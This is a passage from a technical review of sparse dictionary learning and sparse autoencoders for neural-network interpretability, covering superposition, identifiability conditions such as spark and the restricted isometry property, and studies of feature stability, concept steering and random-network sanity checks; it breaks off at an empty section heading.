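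When testing a model on new combinations of factors, the researcher should state exactly which combinations were missing from training and include factors that affect the same pixels. If each factor affects different pixels, a model may pass by learning a separate rule for each part of the image. Testing the encoder, decoder and predictor separately shows which of them fails.

Finally, the comparison has to count every label. If a researcher uses 1,000 labelled images to pick the most disentangled run and then trains a predictor on another 100, the competing supervised network should get all 1,100.

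## Sparse dictionary learning: when are the features inside a network unique?

Interpretability researchers usually start with a trained network and look for meaningful directions in its activations, the numbers that a layer computes for each input. They look for directions rather than single neurons because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features of the input. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Recovering those features is another disentanglement problem, but the conditions for a unique answer are different.

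### More features than dimensions

Elhage and others at Anthropic set out the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). An activation vector h is a sum of feature directions wᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's value fᵢ:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

A layer with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so if the number of features d is larger than m, some of the features' directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours in two dimensions, where there are too few neurons for each colour to have its own.

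Overlap does little harm if features are rarely active together. Suppose two features share one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂, and neither is ever negative. A decoder can estimate f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. It recovers values of 0.8 and 0 exactly, but returns 0.5 and 0 when the values are 0.8 and 0.3. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that a ReLU decoder's unexplained variance approaches zero as two such features become sparser, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

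The small ReLU networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* learned arrangements of this kind, with directions in opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. It was unclear how far this applies to large networks. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for such arrangements, because neurons also become polysemantic when perpendicular feature directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes, as Shi and colleagues point out.

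### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features from activations alone. Let x be an activation vector with N dimensions, and let the columns of D be the K atoms of the dictionary, with K larger than N. The SAE computes a sparse code z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(W(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b.

Training learns W, D and b. The two common variants differ in σ and in the loss:

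- **ReLU.** σ sets negative entries to zero, and the loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The L1 penalty ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.
- **TopK.** σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone.

O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, fix the length of every atom at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the L1 penalty by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients of features that are present, and TopK avoids this shrinkage.

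### What carries over from the 2019 theorem

| | Disentangling images | Sparse dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Images | A trained network's activations |
| Decoder | Nonlinear | Linear |
| Size of the code | Usually far fewer coordinates than pixels | More atoms than dimensions |
| Main assumption | Independent factors | Few active atoms per input |

The construction in the 2019 theorem does not apply to sparse dictionary learning, because a linear decoder cannot undo its nonlinear transformations. Such a decoder could undo a rotation, but the rotation would make the code less sparse by spreading one active coordinate over several.

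Sparse dictionary learning also needs an assumption to make its features unique. Without a sparsity constraint, any invertible linear mixing of the code gives another solution that fits equally well, much as any rotation does in factor analysis. The constraint has to rule out these alternatives, and it leads to the true features only if those features are sparse. Two sparse autoencoders can also learn the same wrong dictionary, so their agreement doesn't show that either is correct.

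When the dictionary D has more atoms than dimensions, the code z may also be ambiguous even if D is known exactly, because x = Dz has infinitely many solutions. This problem doesn't arise when the mixing function has an inverse, since each image then has only one set of factor values.

### Two exact codes for one point

Take three atoms in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and the diagonal d₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The point (2, 1) has two exact codes with two active atoms each and no negative coefficients:

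| Code | Reconstruction | L1 penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2d₁ + d₂ | 3 |
| (1, 0, √2) | d₁ + √2d₃ | 2.41 |

A TopK loss with k = 2 is zero for both. An L1 penalty favours the code with the diagonal atom, even if the network's real features are d₁ and d₂. (A third code, 2√2d₃ − d₂, needs a negative coefficient, which a ReLU excludes.)

The same preference can affect which atoms an SAE learns, as Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* Suppose d₁ and d₂ are true features that often occur together at strength 1, giving the point (1, 1). Representing this point with both atoms gives an L1 norm of 2, while using the diagonal atom alone gives 1.41. An encoder can use the diagonal atom for this point and the true atoms for (1, 0) and (0, 1) by computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for d₁, ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for d₂, and √2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) for the diagonal atom.

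In Till's example the SAE has only three atoms, and a rare third feature also needs one. With λ = 0.1, the diagonal atom lowers the loss by about 0.06 on each input where the first two features occur together. If the third feature is perpendicular to the others and has strength 1, leaving it out raises the loss by about 0.9 whenever it appears. Learning the combination instead of the third feature therefore gives a lower total loss if the combination is more than about 15 times as common.

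More atoms would make room for the rare feature, but also for more combinations. Till used this to explain why wider SAEs split features. Anthropic had found a single atom for the word "the" in mathematical prose using a 512-atom dictionary, and separate atoms for "the" in different branches of mathematics using a 16,384-atom dictionary. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the finer atoms were closer to the network's true features, whereas Till thought they were combinations of "the" with a topic. Both accounts predict splitting, so splitting alone can't show which is right.

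### When codes and dictionaries are unique

Suppose two codes z and z′ each have at most k active atoms and give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, the two codes must be identical. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, so uniqueness is guaranteed when the spark exceeds 2k. The three atoms in the plane have a spark of 3, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active atom.

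Spark does not measure how close atoms are to being linearly dependent, and when they are nearly dependent, a small error in x can change the code completely. A stricter test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two atoms, and guarantees unique codes if k < ½(1 + 1/μ). This test is too strict for a typical SAE. Any set of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least about 0.033, so the test cannot guarantee uniqueness for codes with more than 15 active atoms.

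The restricted isometry property (RIP) considers whole groups of atoms instead of pairs. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. If it holds for vectors with 2k nonzero entries and δ is below 1, codes with k active atoms are unique. They are also stable, since two codes whose reconstructions differ by ε can differ by at most ε/√(1 − δ). The atoms in the plane fail, because the difference between the two codes for (2, 1) has a squared length of 4 but reconstructs to zero.

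Compressed sensing, the field that studies such recovery, shows that suitable dictionaries exist when the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k log(K/k). For k = 40 active atoms out of K = 4,096, this threshold is about 185 times the constant. Checking whether a particular dictionary is suitable is hard, since there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096.

When the dictionary is unknown, the atoms must also appear in varied combinations. If two atoms always appear together, the data determine the plane they span, but not which two directions in it are the atoms. If one of them also appears with a third atom, the data contain a second plane, which meets the first in a line along the shared atom. Pairs of images that share different sets of factors isolate a factor in much the same way.

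Even when the best code is unique, an SAE may not compute it. O'Neill and Klindt proved that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity cannot recover all sparse codes with two or more active atoms when there are more atoms than dimensions. A similar limit holds in the plane. For points with positive coordinates, the code with the lowest L1 penalty gives the diagonal atom a coefficient of √2 times the smaller coordinate, and a single ReLU of a linear function cannot compute that minimum.

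### A stable dictionary can have unstable codes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) applied these ideas to SAEs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They aimed to make both the dictionary and the codes statistically identifiable, up to the order and signs of the atoms.

Nelson and colleagues proved that comparing dictionaries alone, as researchers had often done, is not enough to measure stability. They constructed a dictionary in which k atoms lie along separate axes and two more lie in the plane of the last two of these axes, in directions such as (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). All remaining atoms lie in the space that the first k span. An encoder can describe any reconstruction with either the atoms on the last two of these axes or the two slanted atoms. So for any encoder that uses this plane, another has the same reconstruction error but activates different atoms on some inputs.

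The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that SAEs learn them. Packing thousands of atoms into a k-dimensional space is an extreme case, and how often real codes are ambiguous has to be measured.

To guarantee stable codes, Nelson and colleagues relax the RIP so that it covers only combinations of atoms that actually occur. Draw two inputs independently, and let S be the set of atoms active in either. Their approximate RIP requires the RIP inequality for all vectors that use only atoms in S. A measure of how far the atoms in S are from this ideal is

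R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the atoms. Perpendicular atoms score 0. The three atoms in the plane have eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2 and score 0.67.

The main theorem says that two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes if both satisfy the approximate RIP, both reconstruct every activation accurately, and the data are varied enough. For every atom, some pair of inputs must share that atom and no other. The strengths of the atoms must also vary freely, so that the codes for each active set do not all lie in a thinner slice of the space. The proof has four steps:

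1. Each set of k active atoms spans a flat patch of activation space. The approximate RIP keeps different patches well apart except where they share atoms.
2. Because both SAEs reconstruct the same varied activations accurately, each patch of one SAE lies close to a patch of the other.
3. Two patches that share exactly one atom must correspond to two patches that also share exactly one atom. This matches the individual atoms.
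4. The matching is one-to-one and the same for all inputs, so it aligns the codes as well.

The errors in the atoms and codes shrink in proportion to the reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues later formalised the core of the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. While doing this, they found that their original condition on varied strengths was too weak and replaced it.

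With 40 active atoms, the proof's accuracy condition requires a reconstruction error of at most about 1 per cent of an activation's length, even when the atoms are perpendicular and the codes are ideally varied. Nelson and colleagues measured errors of about 40 to 50 per cent on real networks. The theorem therefore identifies what should make SAEs stable, but does not guarantee that current ones are.

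### Changes to training and their effects

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE, adding them one at a time:

- **Signed coefficients.** AbsTopK, a variant that Zhu and others proposed in 2025, keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, whatever their signs. A TopK SAE often spends two atoms on a direction and its opposite, and AbsTopK needs only one.
- **A penalty on overlapping atoms.** The loss gains 0.1 times an estimate of R(S), where S contains the 2k atoms with the largest coefficients before sparsification. They call the result iSAE.
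- **A multistep encoder.** The encoder repeats z ← AbsTopK(Az + W(x − b)) five times, starting from zero, with a learned matrix A. Each step can correct the last, which a single linear map cannot do. This version is iSAE-ME.

They trained each version with different random seeds on three kinds of data: synthetic data from a known random dictionary, activations from the language model Pythia-160M, and activations from the image model DINOv2. Every run used 768 dimensions, 4,096 atoms and k = 40. In the table, "atoms" is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms from two runs. "Codes" is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

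| Model | Synthetic: atoms | Synthetic: codes | Pythia: atoms | Pythia: codes | DINOv2: atoms | DINOv2: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

A code overlap of 0.40 means two runs share about 23 of the 40 active atoms for a typical input, and 0.63 means they share about 31.

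On synthetic data, the changes solved the problem almost completely. The AbsTopK row also shows that the atoms of two dictionaries can nearly match while their codes differ. The encoder caused this difference. When Nelson and colleagues computed codes from the same dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method that picks atoms one at a time, the overlap rose from 0.49 to 0.91. On a harder synthetic test, with atoms in clusters, iSAE-ME scored 0.87.

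The gains on real activations were mixed. On Pythia, signed coefficients alone gave the most stable codes. The overlap penalty lowered R(S) on Pythia from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.10 expected of 80 random directions, but it made the codes less stable, whereas on DINOv2 it made them more stable. The multistep encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both networks, but its runs shared fewer active atoms than those of plain TopK. On Pythia, its coefficients still differed less between runs than TopK's did, which suggests that many of the atoms that differed between runs were only weakly active.

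Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mainly to optimisation, but say the SAEs may be too small to represent the activations. Greater stability brought no clear practical benefit. On a standard set of tests with Pythia, all four versions detected known concepts about equally well, and plain TopK was best at removing spurious correlations.

### Why a linear decoder might be right

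All of these results assume that activations are sums of feature directions. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect this in classifiers. In its model, the factors z form a point on a sphere, and an invertible function turns z into an image. The points in each class c cluster around a centre v_c, with density proportional to exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩), where κ sets how tightly they cluster. If the classes are numerous and spread out, and a network with a linear final layer reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, then the network's representation is a linear function of z.

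If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives log-odds of κ⟨v_c − v_c′, z⟩ between classes c and c′, which is linear in z. The best classifier must output the same log-odds, and its final layer computes them as a linear function of the representation. With enough classes, the representation itself must then be linear in z.

In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear function of the representation explained 99.8 per cent of the factors' variance. This fell to 82 per cent with 20 factors and to 66 per cent with tightly clustered classes. Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to recognise object categories on the usual disentanglement data sets. On Shapes3D, a linear readout of object size from the network had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 for a readout from raw pixels. They left out circular factors.

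In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) combine this theorem with compressed sensing. Classification would make the representation linear in the factors, and sparse coding would then separate them. But as they acknowledge, the theorem assumes as many dimensions as factors. Under superposition, there are fewer dimensions than factors. The theorem also places the factors on a sphere, where most are active at once, whereas sparse coding needs most of them to be zero. It therefore makes a linear decoder plausible but doesn't justify one for the case SAEs address.

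### When features are not sparse enough

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that the decoder is linear and ask whether an SAE recovers the true features. They analyse an SAE that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, with no bias and no L1 penalty. When the feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, they derive a solution whose atoms are exactly the true directions. Its coefficients can still be wrong:

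| Feature directions | True values | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| Three directions 120 degrees apart | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

In the top row, the strongest feature shrinks to less than half the value of the weakest, and another drops to zero. No decoder could prevent this without further information, because the true and recovered values produce the same activation, (0.5, 0.2). In the bottom row, the encoder causes part of the loss. The values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reproduce the activation exactly and keep two of the three features, but the SAE keeps only one.

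These errors disappear when features are so sparse that only one is active at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions are then optimal, provided that no two of them have a positive dot product. A space can hold at most twice as many such directions as it has dimensions, far fewer than a network would represent under the superposition hypothesis.

In the example with three directions, their supposedly optimal closed-form solution doesn't reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly, but an SAE with four atoms along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) does. With enough atoms and no sparsity penalty, low reconstruction error therefore doesn't favour the true features.

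As a remedy, Cui and colleagues give more weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions that seem to mix fewer features. On Pythia-160M, this raised an automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. To compute the score, one language model describes the inputs that activate an atom most, and another uses the description to predict which other inputs activate it. A common combination of features, such as "the" in mathematical prose, can also be easy to describe, so a higher score is not direct evidence that the atoms are closer to the true features.

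## Checking the features of a sparse autoencoder

Without a list of true features, researchers have to check an SAE's features indirectly. They can retrain the SAE to see whether the same features return, test it on concepts they already know, or compare it with simpler methods and random controls. Disentanglement researchers used similar checks in the 2019 study and related work, but the two sets of checks are only partly comparable.

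### Matching features across runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features of two runs so that the average cosine similarity between the paired features' directions was as high as possible. Suppose feature 1 of the first run has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two features of the second run, and feature 2 has 0.85 and 0.1. The algorithm chooses the pairs with similarities of 0.8 and 0.85, whereas pairing the closest features first would give 0.9 and 0.1.

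Paulo and Belrose matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Chance matches are very unlikely at this threshold. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the best of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with a given feature.

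Two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, while two with 131,072 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. The unshared features were often interpretable, though less so on average than the shared ones. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the feature it was matched with in the other run. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features.

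An SAE may be too small to hold all the network's features, so that each run learns a different but equally genuine selection. Any two runs have 42 per cent of their features in common, so if all features were equally likely to be selected, only about 1 per cent of a run's features (0.58⁸) would be missing from all of eight other runs. But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one. Small size can't fully explain this if all features are equally likely to be selected. The runs therefore share a common core, and the remainder may be rare features, arbitrary ones, or a mixture.

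An SAE's features also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction quality was close to the reference's by 25 million tokens, but the features took much longer to stabilise. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, which keeps the largest coefficients across a batch of inputs, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28 to 47 per cent.

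These figures measure agreement with a longer run, not agreement between seeds. In two of the three matched pairs Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. This suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. If so, independent runs might agree less.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that training on a fixed fraction of the data eventually gives the same features as training on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best SAE and that the best SAE is unique up to the order of its features. As with the 2019 theorem, more data cannot make the best SAE unique if it isn't already.

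### How often each feature returns

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. They called a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. They also compared several kinds of SAE. In the table, explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

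| SAE | Active features per input | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.86 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.90 | 60% | 4% |

TopK was less stable than ReLU at both levels of explained variance. But every ReLU run might be learning the same wrong atoms, because an L1 penalty can favour atoms that represent common combinations of features.

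In the main TopK setting, with 64 active features, more training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much sharper effect of sparsity. After a billion tokens, about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active features, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features would be stable with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for activation frequency alone. Such a predictor could remove the need for retraining.

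UDR is the counterpart of this check in disentanglement research. It ranks VAEs higher when their coordinates match those of other runs. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability researchers should prioritise consistency, makes the connection explicit by computing the MCC between two learned dictionaries instead of between a code and the true factors. Duan and colleagues could test UDR against the known factors of dSprites, but no such test is possible for a real language model.

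Another difference, which favours SAEs, is that UDR scores whole models, whereas a researcher can score an SAE's features individually and keep those that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most stable ones to initialise a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

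### Why runs disagree

Researchers disagree about what the instability means. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features. When they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some improved its performance, so the smaller SAE had been incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions and found that many features broke down into others. A feature for "Einstein", for instance, combined "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

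Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features reflect a real structure that each run divides up differently. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the region of activation space they spanned was similar from run to run. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable features, and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction, even when four times as many were removed as stable features.

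A synthetic test shows how this could happen. Gerasimov and colleagues generated 32-dimensional data from 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features almost every time, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

The evidence is less clear-cut in a real model, GPT-2, where the unstable features effectively used, by one measure, 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. The stable features used about 80 per cent. Agreement on such a large region is much weaker evidence than agreement on a plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

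### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a unique set of features does exist and that SAEs recover part of it. They assume that a model's representation of each text x is exactly f(x) = Az(x), where A has M directions and z(x) has at most K nonzero coefficients, all positive. They also assume that distinct sparse codes give clearly distinct representations, which is the lower bound in the restricted isometry property (RIP), and that every set of K features occurs together, at freely varying strengths.

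Now take any other dictionary that satisfies the same half of the RIP and also describes every text exactly. Their uniqueness theorem states that:

- it cannot use fewer than K features for every text;
- if it has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K features for some texts;
- if it has M directions and never uses more than K, it is the original dictionary, possibly reordered.

For example, if a model had 100,000 features with up to 50 active at once, a dictionary with 99,999 directions would need at least 100 active features for some texts. The theorem does not rule out alternatives with more than M directions that use K or more features. It also requires an exact description, but real SAEs leave some reconstruction error.

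A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers SAEs that are too small to hold every feature and reconstruct only approximately. If their sparsity is set correctly, they should still recover the features that are most common in the training data. The condition for a feature is that its frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of all the features beyond the m most common, where m is the size of the SAE. Any two features must also sometimes occur separately. This principle leads to three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on two embedding models (models that turn a whole text into one vector):

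1. **Many features of a small SAE should appear in every larger one.** In SAEs with 4,096 features, 73 per cent of the directions for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs, up to 131,072 features.
2. **SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.** Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched across pairs of data sets. For PCA, the figure was at most 15 per cent.
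3. **Large enough SAEs should recover both broad features and their narrower subtypes.** On hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes.

The third result suggests that broad features lost to feature splitting as an SAE grows should eventually return. In one example, the feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as the SAE grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest, so overly strict sparsity may have caused the splitting.

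These results are encouraging, but a combination of features that is common in all the data might persist just as well as a single true feature. The theorem's guarantee is also much weaker than the observed result. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the theorem guarantees that an SAE with m features recovers about √m of them, up to a constant. For an SAE with 4,096 features, √m is 64, while about 2,900 persisted in the experiment. Those 2,900 make up about 2 per cent of the largest dictionary, so the result is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs agree less.

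Leask and colleagues described features of a large SAE as combinations of features from a small one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse. In their work, a small SAE's feature for "transform" combined a large SAE's features for mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Since researchers can find combinations in both directions, breaking a feature down does not show which features are basic.

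### Testing known concepts

Agreement between runs does not show what a feature represents. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore generated sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for these sentences and scored the SAEs with the metrics used in disentanglement research.

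The SAEs had high DCI disentanglement and informativeness but low completeness. Most features were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a simple classifier typically needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Joshi and colleagues found that extra coordinates can raise the disentanglement score even when every coordinate is mixed, so the SAEs' high score is weaker evidence than it looks. Probes, which are linear classifiers trained on labels, had a clearly higher MCC than the SAEs unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data.

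Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one concept without changing the others. For each concept they found the most strongly correlated feature, set it to five times its highest normal value while the model was running, and measured the change in every concept with classifiers on the final layer. They summarised the changes with two ratios:

- **Selectivity** is the feature's effect on its own concept divided by the sum of its effects on other concepts.
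- **Independence** is the effect on a concept of its own feature divided by the sum of the effects of the other concepts' features.

These closely resemble the restrictiveness and consistency that Shu and colleagues defined for image generators. When the concepts were only weakly correlated in training, average selectivity was 0.84 on Pythia and 0.45 on Gemma for TopK SAEs, and 0.29 and 0.25 for ReLU SAEs. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one, although each may be small.

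The effect of changing two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). The side effects therefore came from individual features, each of which predictably influenced several concepts, rather than from interactions between features. Mueller and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input are often not the ones that control it in the output. The size of the intervention may also have contributed to the side effects, since five times a feature's maximum is well outside the range the model normally uses.

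Researchers can run a similar test on dSprites by changing one coordinate of a VAE's code and decoding the result. But a VAE's decoder is trained together with the code, whereas the later layers of a language model were trained before the SAE existed. Those layers may also have learned real associations, such as that fantasy stories are usually in the past tense, so some side effects may reflect associations the model learned from text rather than a fault in the SAE. Testing only four labelled concepts also cannot reveal side effects on the other concepts the model represents.

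### Comparing SAEs with simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with simpler methods of detecting and steering concepts. Detection means deciding whether a text contains a concept, and steering means making the model include the concept in its answers. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models from published descriptions of SAE features, and had a language model write 144 labelled training examples for each concept. A language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 for relevance, fluency and use of the concept.

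| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest methods. It takes the average activation for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the resulting direction. It was better than the SAE at both tasks.

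The last two rows show that poor descriptions caused much of the SAE's failure at detection. Choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the SAE's AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but this was hardly better than counting words. The labels did not help with steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tended to focus on single words and miss more abstract concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that better labels do improve steering. They matched SAE features to the tags users had given posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, filtered out rare tags and features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. For several of the site's forums, steering with these features scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, but below prompting.

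This shows that some SAE features work well for steering, but the comparison with LoRA is not quite fair. AxBench tests every method on the same concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature. Their concepts also seem to have been easier, because prompting scored higher on them too. A fair comparison would train LoRA on the same selected concepts.

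Locatello and colleagues had asked for the same kind of comparison for VAEs selected with labels. The comparison is less complete for SAEs because researchers often use them to find concepts they had not thought to look for. AxBench cannot measure this use because it specifies every concept beforehand. This problem does not arise with dSprites, where all the factors are known in advance.

### Random networks and random features

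If an SAE's features reveal what a network has learned, an SAE trained on an untrained network should have less interpretable features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and automatically scored how interpretable the features were. The scores were similar to those for the trained models, especially when the models were larger.

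The features may still be meaningful, because text itself consists of words and topics that each appear only occasionally, and a random network may preserve that structure. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas features from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Features from random networks also recurred less often. When Gerasimov and colleagues randomised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the interpretability scores could remain high.

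In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but restricted the SAE. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. A third version froze the encoder instead. On Gemma-2-2B, the restricted SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72). They did about as well at editing specific facts (0.73 against 0.72).

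The second version is less random than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, which may be enough to make it useful. But if two such SAEs started from different random directions and moved towards the same feature, their directions would have a cosine of only about 0.36 with each other. The matching test would count these as different features, even though the standard benchmarks rate the SAEs highly.

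Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

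This test is hard because the compressed-sensing quantity k log(K/k) is about 101, slightly more than the number of dimensions. But difficulty alone does not explain the failures, because TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally common. The other three SAEs recovered almost none in that setting, even though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

Synthetic activations let researchers check an SAE against known features, much as dSprites lets them check a VAE against known factors. But dSprites images come from a drawing program that was not designed around any VAE's assumptions, while synthetic activations are built as sums of sparse features, which is the structure an SAE assumes. They therefore cannot show how an SAE behaves when a real network stores information in some other way.

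## Training networks to have interpretable features

Because of the impossibility theorem, anyone designing a method for finding interpretable features has to choose an assumption or add information. Unlike a set of images, a trained network also lets researchers read its weights, compute its gradients and change its activations while it runs.

### The geometry an SAE assumes

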